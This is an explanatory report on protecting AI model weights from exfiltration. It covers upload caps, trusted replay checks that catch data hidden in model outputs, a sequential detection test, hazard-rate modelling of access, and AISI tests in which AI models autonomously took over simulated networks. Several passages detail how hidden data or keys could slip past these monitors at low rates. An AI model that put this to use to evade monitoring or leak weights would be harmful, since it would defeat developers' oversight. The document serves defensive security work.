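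They preferred the third, a forensic watermark that identifies a particular copy, like the mark that may have helped Mistral trace its leak. The watermark's 128-bit label records where and when the copy was made. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read the whole label after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens.

That test is mild compared with the attack in the same paper, where the thief compresses the weights to about 1 bit each and then retrains on up to a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test. The watermark test included no such compression, and the researchers did not deliberately try to remove the mark. Even a mark that survived all this would only help the developer find the compromised server and fix the vulnerability before the next theft.

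### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can lower the covert rate directly by capping how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argued that this could work because the weights are so large. Over its life, a developer's best model would probably send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights take up, and perhaps much less. Customers' prompts don't count towards the cap because they travel inwards, and much of the model's intermediate reasoning can stay on the servers.

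A cap is also simple enough to enforce with dedicated hardware on the cable, so it can work even when the intruder controls every computer behind it. The post gave about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. These are guesses by one writer who disclaims expertise in security.

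RAND's experts had what the report called a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. RAND's suggested figures help explain the disagreement. At SL4, RAND proposes that hardware restrict all continuous output each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5 per cent. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day.

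A research cluster might manage with RAND's cap, but a popular chatbot could not. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, some 7,300 times that cap. If the service set its limit at ordinary demand, an attacker who took over all the traffic could remove a terabyte of weights in a day. A real attacker could use only part of the traffic, because customers would notice if every answer turned to nonsense. Even so, the higher limit would give the developer only days or weeks to react, whereas RAND was aiming for years.

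Individual researchers' limits also add up. At SL3, RAND suggests letting approved researchers run their own code on the weights if their combined output stays below, for example, 1 per cent of the weights' size a year. It also suggests capping each researcher at 1 gigabyte a month and the number of accounts at perhaps 50. Fifty full quotas would total 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the combined limit for a one-terabyte model. If the model's effective size is a tenth of that, as RAND tells developers to assume, an intruder who hijacked all 50 accounts could take the weights in two months. The developer needs to enforce the combined limit as well as the individual ones, and recalculate the combined limit whenever it adds accounts.

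At least one developer limits outbound traffic. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic introduced the limits with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to prevent theft of the whole set of weights. In its own report on the measures, Anthropic lists bandwidth controls alongside a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, and says the measures are meant to stop non-state attackers.

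Caps become more practical if the answers take up less space. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers briefly, then encoded them using a language model available to both sender and receiver. This reduced the text to between 3.4 and 3.9 per cent of its original size. If a developer could lower its cap 25-fold as a result, and the attacker could still use the same share of the traffic, the five-day theft in the earlier example would take 125 days. Its chance of success would fall from 95 to about 28 per cent. However, customers would receive the shorter answers, and some would want the detail that had been cut.

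The same study tested a much more extreme case, in which only ten bits leave the protected server. Anthropic's small model Haiku attempts a problem, asks the larger model Opus ten yes-or-no questions about it, and revises its answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this fixed 23.3 per cent of the answers that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. But Haiku fixed 19.1 per cent when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from trying again. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, Haiku fixed more by answering its own questions (10.8 per cent) than by asking Opus (6.9 per cent). Ten bits helped more on geometry problems, but they cannot replace a full answer from the larger model.

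An upload limit does not stop an intruder from using the model on the compromised servers. Redwood Research points out that someone who controls the servers could run the model for their own purposes without the usual monitoring, although this is probably much less harmful than stealing the weights.

### Replaying answers on a trusted server

In a 2025 study, Rinberg and colleagues reduce the share of traffic that can carry hidden data. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second server should choose the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in the answers has to change some of those choices.

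The developer therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server replays a random sample. This takes less computing than producing the answers, because the model can check a finished text in one pass. Even uncompromised servers don't always produce identical answers, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could come out more than one way. The checker estimates how likely each token was given normal rounding differences and flags those that these differences are unlikely to explain.

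The researchers tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who avoided the flags could send out less than 0.5 per cent of the information that the same traffic could otherwise carry. At that rate, an attacker who could otherwise steal a one-terabyte model in a day would need over 200 days.

This is an upper bound on the leak, and a real attacker would probably extract less. But the calculation assumes the weights can't be compressed. If the attacker could compress them 14-fold, copying them would take about 14 days instead of 200, so a developer shouldn't quote the 200-fold figure on its own.

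The paper's abstract gives the false alarm rate as 1 per cent of tokens, but its list of contributions gives it as 0.01 per cent. If false alarms were independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain at least one about 99 per cent of the time at the higher rate and about 5 per cent of the time at the lower rate.

The guarantee holds only if the developer separately ensures that the intruder cannot alter the logs, take over the checking server, choose the seeds, or predict which answers the checker will replay. The intruder must also have no other way to send data out of the server, such as through the timing of replies. Under these conditions, the sample can be small. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The checker still has to recognise it, and the 2025 study left open how to combine weak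 signs from many answers when deciding whether to raise the alarm.

### A test that can run after every response

Combining the evidence is hard because every check is another chance for a false alarm. If each check has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 250 checks will produce at least one about 92 per cent of the time. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 per cent, even if the developer checks it after every response indefinitely.

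The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each response it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. The test chooses λ before it sees the response.

Suppose q is 0.2 and λ is 1. A suspicious response multiplies the score by 1.8, and any other response multiplies it by 0.8. When the server is honest, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. It then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, the level that triggers the alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 1 in 200 for the possibility that they estimated q too low, which brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1 per cent. If an attack raised the share of suspicious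 responses to 60 per cent, the score would typically reach 200 after about 20 responses.

The test measures how close the choice between the two leading tokens was, because counting mismatches would not work. Between 41 and 87 per cent of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. Rounding can easily change which token is chosen when the two are nearly tied, so a mismatch there means little, but it rarely does so when one is clearly ahead. The full version averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold.

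The researchers simulated two attackers on four open models, with 1,000 sequences of 250 responses for each setting. The weaker attacker could not see the seed. The test caught all of these attacks, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic.

For comparison, they set the 2025 checker to raise an alarm at the first token in its most serious category. It caught none of the weaker attacks and raised an alarm on every honest sequence used in that comparison. They chose this alarm policy themselves because the earlier study had not proposed one. The false alarms are easy to explain, since the 250 honest test responses from the smallest model contained about 52,000 tokens, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per token would produce about five flags.

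The stronger attacker knew the seed and could restrict its changes to near-ties. The next table shows the share of these attacks that the new test caught within 250 responses, at three rates of hidden data (in bits per token).

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 | 45.9% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
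| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 1.7% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two models are mixtures of experts, a common design in which each token passes through only part of the model. They produced more honest mismatches, which made the attacks harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design caused this. A longer sequence might expose some of the missed attacks, and so might a larger honest sample, since they estimated q from only 125 responses per model. But if suspicious responses stay rarer than q, the score will not tend to grow, however long the developer waits.

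The false-alarm guarantee also holds only while conditions stay the same. A software update or a change in what customers ask can alter the mismatch rate on an uncompromised server, so the developer has to calibrate the test again. This must happen when the developer knows the server is clean, because an intruder already active during calibration would make the attack look normal. The simulated attackers relied on an accomplice who received the scores of the leading tokens. Anthropic's API does not return these scores, so the tested attack would not work there, but an attacker could probably carry out a slower version without them.

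Hidden data escapes detection only at rates low enough to delay the theft of a large model considerably. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day produces roughly 250 billion tokens of about four bytes each. If every answer carried hidden data at 0.03 bits per token, copying out one terabyte of weights would take almost three years, or about 75 days if the weights were first compressed 14-fold.

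An attacker could copy out an encryption key much faster than the weights themselves, because the key is far smaller. RAND recommends encrypting stored weights with keys of at least 256 bits. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test. A thief who had already stolen an encrypted backup would need only its key from the server, so a developer should keep its backup keys off the machines that answer customers.

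## How to model access that changes

A developer can lose control of a model in several ways, and the time it takes to copy weights out of a server matters for only one of them. Most developers also have employees, suppliers and customers with some form of access, and the size of each group changes from year to year. To see which group matters most, a developer needs a list of who has what access, what could change it, and how often that is likely to happen.

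The list also has to stay current. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes safety engineering as a cycle of assessing risks and choosing measures against them, which should continue after a product goes on the market. A cycle for access to model weights could have six steps.

### Six steps

1. List every copy of the weights and every right of access. This includes backups, compressed versions and drives awaiting disposal, as well as shared passwords and permission to restore a backup.
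2. Assign each holder a kind of access (query, partial, white-box, write, or an uncontrolled copy), according to what that person or company could do in practice. Some holders will have more than one kind.
3. List the events that would change each holder's access, such as a resignation, a new API feature or a breach at a supplier.
4. Estimate a hazard rate for each path, meaning the number of successful breaches to expect along it in a year.
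5. Mark every uncontrolled copy as irreversible. An account can come off the list once the developer has closed it, but a leaked file stays on the list for good.
6. Name in advance the events that will require a new analysis, and the person who has to report each one.

Part of the list for an invented developer might look like this.

| Holder | Access now | Event that would widen it | Access afterwards | Can the developer undo it? |
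|---|---|---|---|---|
| API customer | Query | The API starts to return output scores | Partial | It can hide the scores again, but the customer keeps those already collected |
| Outside tester on the developer's servers | White-box | The tester finds a way to copy the file | Uncontrolled copy | No |
| Customer's administrator | Control of a server that holds encrypted weights | The administrator defeats the encryption | Uncontrolled copy | No |
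| Firmware supplier | None | An intruder alters an update | Write | Yes, if it notices and has a clean copy |

The firmware supplier belongs on the list even though it currently has no access, because its updates run on the machines that hold the weights. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that no checklist, including their own catalogue of risks, is exhaustive, and suggest combining checklists with the judgement of experienced specialists. A developer can also add a line for paths it has not thought of, with its own hazard rate, since omitting the line amounts to setting that rate at zero.

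The last step should follow events such as a new site, a new product, a change in what the API returns, the departure of an administrator or an incident at a supplier. An annual review is not enough, because a company can open many customer sites in a year.

### Attackers can change roles

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats to machine-learning systems from incident databases and research papers. It describes attackers by position and knowledge. An insider is usually a trusted person, such as an employee, and an outsider works remotely. Either may have one of three levels of knowledge.

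| Level | What the attacker has, according to the study | Closest term in this account |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The public API, used like any customer, but no access to the model, code or training data | Query access |
| Grey-box | Part of the architecture, or some information about training | Partial access |
| White-box | The architecture, and access to the model or training data that allows interference with training | White-box access, sometimes with write access |

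Position and knowledge are worth recording separately because they can change at different times. An engineer who resigns becomes an outsider but still knows how the model works. The contractor in the Mythos Preview case was a trusted evaluator with only query access. The white-box level, however, is too broad for planning a response because it groups a tester working on the developer's server with a thief and a saboteur.

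### Adding up the hazards

Suppose a path has a hazard rate of h per year. If the year is divided into n short periods, the chance of getting through each one without a breach is about 1 − h/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − h/n)ⁿ. As the periods become shorter, this approaches exp(−h), where exp is the exponential function. If several paths are independent, their chances of staying safe multiply, which means their hazard rates add. The chance of at least one breach in a year is therefore

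P = 1 − exp(−sum of yearly hazards)

For an illustrative developer with invented rates, the sum is as follows.

| Path | Number | Yearly hazard of each | Yearly hazard of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can copy the weights | 40 | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Customer sites | 3 | 1% | 0.03 |
| Supplier | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.09 |

This gives a 9 per cent chance of a leak in a year. If nothing changes, the total over three years is 0.27, which gives about a 24 per cent chance of a leak in that time.

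Now suppose the product sells well and the number of customer sites grows to 10 in the second year and 30 in the third.

| Year | Customer sites | Yearly hazard | Chance of a leak in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.36 | 30% |

The hazards for the three years now add up to 0.61, and the chance of a leak is about 46 per cent. Nobody has become more careless, and each site is still only half as risky as the supplier, but the sites account for 70 per cent of the hazard. To bring the third year back to 0.09 without closing any sites, the developer would have to make each one ten times as safe.

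The formula counts any number of breaches as one failure. This is right for an uncontrolled copy, because the first leak is permanent. The formula is less suitable for access that the developer can end, such as former employees' accounts that still work, because the length of each breach also matters.

### Invented inputs

The arithmetic is much more reliable than the rates used in it. No public record shows how often a customer's administrator copies a model, so a developer has to rely on judgement. RAND had the same problem with its feasibility scores. It asked experts for estimates, invited their comments on the provisional results, and then discussed the scores with them in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and the published scores are rounded averages. A developer could use the same procedure with its own staff and outside advisers, but it should keep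 the highest and lowest estimates, since an average hides disagreement.

It can then change one rate at a time to see which affects the estimate most. The next table shows the results for the growing company, where the original estimate was 46 per cent over three years.

| Rate changed | Risk if the true rate is a third as high | Risk if it is three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 41% | 57% |
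| Customer sites | 28% | 77% |
| Supplier | 43% | 52% |
| All three | 18% | 84% |

A range of 18 to 84 per cent is too wide to support a claim that the weights are safe. But the table shows that the developer should spend its next month investigating customer sites, because an error about them changes the result far more than an error about the supplier.

A record with no known leaks does little to narrow the range of plausible hazard rates. A developer with a yearly hazard of 0.09 would go three years without a leak about 76 per cent of the time, and one with three times that hazard would still do so about 44 per cent of the time. The developer may also have had a leak it never noticed.

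Giving every site the same rate is another simplification. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, August 2026) describes simulated attacks by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on two organisations. The testers got into both. The water facility quickly isolated them and shut down their attempts to go further, but the government organisation did not act on its security alerts. Two organisations are a very small sample, but a model of a theft that takes days would clearly need a different rate for each. A developer can ask for the results of a similar test before sending a customer the weights.

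### When failures are connected

The formula also assumes that paths fail independently, but customer sites often share software, and so do phones. Suppose half of each site's 1 per cent hazard comes from its own staff, and the other half from a flaw that would open every site at once. The combined hazard of the 30 sites is then 30 × 0.005 + 0.005, or 0.155. Adding the sites' hazards would give 0.30, because it counts the shared flaw 30 times.

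Conversely, a developer will underestimate the total risk if it assesses each customer's locks, guards and administrators but forgets the software they share. The safest approach is to list each shared cause as a separate path. For example, the attacks on confidential computing would be a single entry that affects every site with the vulnerable processors.

Shared causes matter more for some kinds of harm than others. If the developer fears an uncontrolled copy, losing one site is almost as bad as losing 30. If it fears sabotage, an attacker who can change the model in 30 hospitals at once is far more dangerous than one who can change it in a single hospital. The analysis should therefore record both how likely an event is and how many sites it would affect.

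### Attacks are getting cheaper

Hazard rates can rise even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers get better tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by letting AI models attack simulated company networks. It spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build its hardest network so far, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

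AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a smaller, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts, the best result at that time.

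Several conditions favoured the models, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network had automatic protection software but no security team to respond to an attack. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well on simulated machines, and the software patches dated from before September 2026. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models' goal was also narrower than stealing weights. Taking over an administrator's account is an important step towards that, but the thief would still have to get a very large file past any limits on outgoing data.

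AISI also cautions that the network was unusual because it was entirely on-premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services. This caveat matters less for on-premises model deployments, since a customer that insists on running a model in its own building may well have a similar network.

The costs in the test are well below the $1,000 that RAND allowed for an amateur's operation in 2024. An amateur cannot simply rent GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but open-weight models are catching up. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that for roughly $1,000, GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update.

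The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

A hazard rate depends on both a model's ability to break into a network and the number of attacks. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC attributed the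 lower cost of these attacks largely to free hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access. It added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, so ordinary fixes would still have helped.

If the rates for customer sites and the supplier double every year while the rate for staff stays the same, the three-year risk with three sites throughout rises from 24 to about 37 per cent. If the company also grows to 30 sites, the yearly hazards become 0.09, 0.28 and 1.32, and the doubling raises the risk from 46 to about 82 per cent. The doubling is invented for illustration, and defenders who use AI to find and fix their own flaws could slow or reverse it. But a developer that keeps its launch-year rates is predicting that attackers will not improve.

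Estimates of attackers' abilities go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task a frontier model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. Experts who estimated the likelihood of theft a year ago were therefore judging much weaker tools, although a sixfold increase in task length does not make theft six times as likely.

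A major test result should therefore trigger a new analysis, just as a new customer site does. The NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models is changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". After testing Astra before release, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said it had therefore expanded its tests of its safeguards and security controls.

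### How long secrecy matters

A thief gains less from a stolen model once anyone can download one that is equally capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how long this takes. For each major open-weight model, he found the first publicly available proprietary model to have reached the same score on an index of general ability.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

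Other estimates of the lag differ. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. AISI found that the lag on cybersecurity tasks had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured in 2025, but warned that this did not predict whether open models would match more recent jumps in ability. All these estimates are based on models that open developers have already matched. Nobody knows how long open developers will take to match Claude Fable 5.2, the leading proprietary model in Raschka's comparison.

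A shorter period of secrecy lowers the chance of a leak that matters. At the growing company's third-year rate of 0.36, the chance of a leak is about 9 per cent over 93 days, 16 per cent over 177 days and 26 per cent over ten months. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the period should start when training ends rather than at release.

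However, a company that regularly releases better models always has a new one to protect. If it replaced its best model every 93 days, the chance of losing a current model during the year would still be about 30 per cent. A single leak does less harm when each model is secret only briefly, but the developer still cannot relax its security. A leak would also end the lag immediately, by giving everyone who downloaded the file a model that open developers might have needed months to match.

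Average scores can also be a poor guide to a particular danger. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A proprietary model with the same average score may therefore have a dangerous skill that the open one lacks. A developer that keeps its weights secret because of such a skill should wait to release them until public models match the skill itself.

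Some things stay sensitive for longer, whatever other models can do:

- Private information in the weights. A hospital's model may have memorised details of its patients, and a better public model does not make those details less private.
- Systems that still run the old model. Someone with a copy can use it to prepare inputs that defeat the live version.
- Write access. People can be harmed by a corrupted model for as long as they rely on it, even if its weights are public.
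- Training methods that the weights help to reveal, until competitors have found better ones.

The list of copies should give a separate end date for each reason a copy needs protection. An old model that is no longer worth stealing for its abilities may still need protection because a hospital uses it every day.

### Recovering from repeated leaks

A developer that has to keep a leaked model in service can try to make the stolen copy less useful for attacking the live system. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) presented an early design for this, called Neo. It protects image classifiers against thieves who use a stolen copy to compute small changes to an image that make the live system misclassify it.

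Neo replaces the leaked model with a new version. Each version learns the real task and also learns to assign the existing labels to a different set of unrelated, computer-generated pictures. For example, one version of an animal classifier might learn to label certain road signs as dogs, and another might label them as cats. This extra training hardly affects how the model responds to ordinary pictures, but it changes how the model responds to unusual ones.

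That alone is not enough. In the tests, pictures designed to fool the leaked versions also fooled the next version 86.6 per cent of the time. Neo therefore adds a filter, which relies on the fact that such a picture fits the leaked version better than the new one. The filter runs each picture through both and flags it if

ℓ(new version) − ℓ(leaked version) ≥ T

where ℓ is the loss, a number that is lower when a model is more confident in the answer given by the new version, and T is a threshold. In one test, the difference was close to zero for ordinary pictures and never above 0.5, but about 1.62 for attacks. The developer sets T by choosing how many ordinary pictures it is willing to flag by mistake.

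The researchers considered a thief who returns again and again and keeps everything from earlier visits.

| After | What the thief can read | What the thief can only query |
|---|---|---|
| The first leak | Version 1 | Version 2 and its filter |
| The second leak | Versions 1 and 2, and the first filter | Version 3 and its filter |
| The tenth leak | Versions 1 to 10, and all their filters | Version 11 and its filter |

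Each leak therefore gives the thief white-box access to one more version, and replacing the leaked version returns them to query access on the live service. The thief can design pictures that fool all the stolen versions, and these pictures fit each version less closely. In one test, the filter's success rate had fallen from over 99 to 81 per cent by the seventh leak.

Shan and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if no more than 20 per cent of attacks worked on the new version. By that standard, Neo recovered from between 7.1 and 10.9 leaks on average, depending on the task and the attack, while existing methods adapted for the same purpose recovered from fewer than two. The new versions lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to get past Neo, the lowest average fell to 5.4 leaks.

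Those results assume that the filter can wrongly flag 5 per cent of ordinary pictures. A hospital that examined 1,000 scans a day would have to check about 50 by hand. When no false alarms were allowed, Neo worked for only about four leaks. The filter also has to run every leaked version, so after seven leaks each picture in one test took 35 milliseconds instead of 5. Because the server has to store those versions, a new thief who breaks in once gets all of them.

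At the growing company's rates, a developer would expect only 0.61 leaks in three years, but seven recoveries may still be too few because leaks are likely to come in clusters. If the developer replaces the model without fixing the vulnerability in its server, the same thief could take several versions within days. Neo also depends on the developer noticing each leak and keeping its training data secure.

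The later defences for phones, VeilNN and BMO, also rely on different versions and have the same weakness, because an attacker can collect and compare the versions. It is unclear how well any of this would work for large language models, which write open-ended text instead of choosing one category. Even a perfect recovery protects only the live service.

### Should a developer assume white-box attackers from the start?

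Shan and colleagues argue that a breach of a valuable model's server is often a question of "when, not if". Defences that rely on secret weights fail as soon as the weights leak. On this view, a developer should design its model to withstand white-box attackers from the start, since it may have no chance to repair the model later.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, consider this assumption unrealistic in many cases. They object that research papers often give the attacker full access to a model without explaining how the attacker would get it. A real attacker has to find the system, get in and avoid notice, and a defender can interrupt any of these steps.

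Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to patients' records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has white-box access to the detection model. They point out that a hospital's IT staff would normally run such a system, so a nurse who asked for access would already attract attention. The attacker would also need to know about roughly 24,700 record requests in a week, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of only 140. An IT worker could have the necessary access but could also bypass the detector altogether.

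They also think the assumption has held back useful defences. Researchers expect a defence to protect an isolated model against an attacker with unlimited access, which almost no defence can do. Simple measures around the model, such as watching for the unusual queries an attacker makes while exploring it, get little credit, although they could stop many attacks before they start.

This argument is strong for a hosted model that attackers still have to query. It is much weaker once someone has a copy, because they can prepare an attack on their own computer without sending queries the developer could detect. It also doesn't apply to a model on a phone, where every owner may be able to access the weights from the first day. Eykholt and colleagues are right that white-box access is often a sign of a larger security failure, but such failures happen, and the developer's customers still need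 protection afterwards.

The disagreement is easier to settle when the threat model accounts for how access may change over time. For a hosted model, a developer can start by assuming query access, use the hazard calculation to estimate the chance of stronger access during the model's life, and check which safeguards would remain if that happened.

| Attacker's access | Safeguards that still work | Safeguards that become weaker | Safeguards that fail |
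|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Account checks, usage limits and logs | Filters and trained refusals, which the attacker can probe by trial and error | None automatically |
| Partial access | Account checks, usage limits and logs | Filters and refusals, because each query reveals more | Defences that depend on hiding the exposed details |
| White-box access on the developer's servers | Account checks, logs and limits on outgoing data | Filters outside the model, and refusals, which the attacker can study directly | Defences that depend on secret weights |
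| Write access | Logs and clean copies stored elsewhere | Filters outside the model, which may miss subtle corruption | Refusals and any other safeguard stored in the weights |
| Uncontrolled copy | Marks that help to trace the source, and replacement versions that protect the live service | Refusals, until the holder removes them | Usage limits, logs, outside filters and account closure, for anything the holder does with the copy |

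Each row of the table covers an attacker who has only the access named there. But someone who takes over a whole server may be able to read the weights, change them and switch off the logs, so the developer should keep the logs and filters on separate machines.

The last entry is the most important for the growing company. The company has about a 46 per cent chance of losing an uncontrolled copy within three years, even if attackers do not improve. If the model would be dangerous without usage limits and outside filters, the company should not rely on those safeguards to justify opening 30 customer sites. It could serve some customers from its own servers, or wait to send them the weights until public models have the same dangerous abilities.
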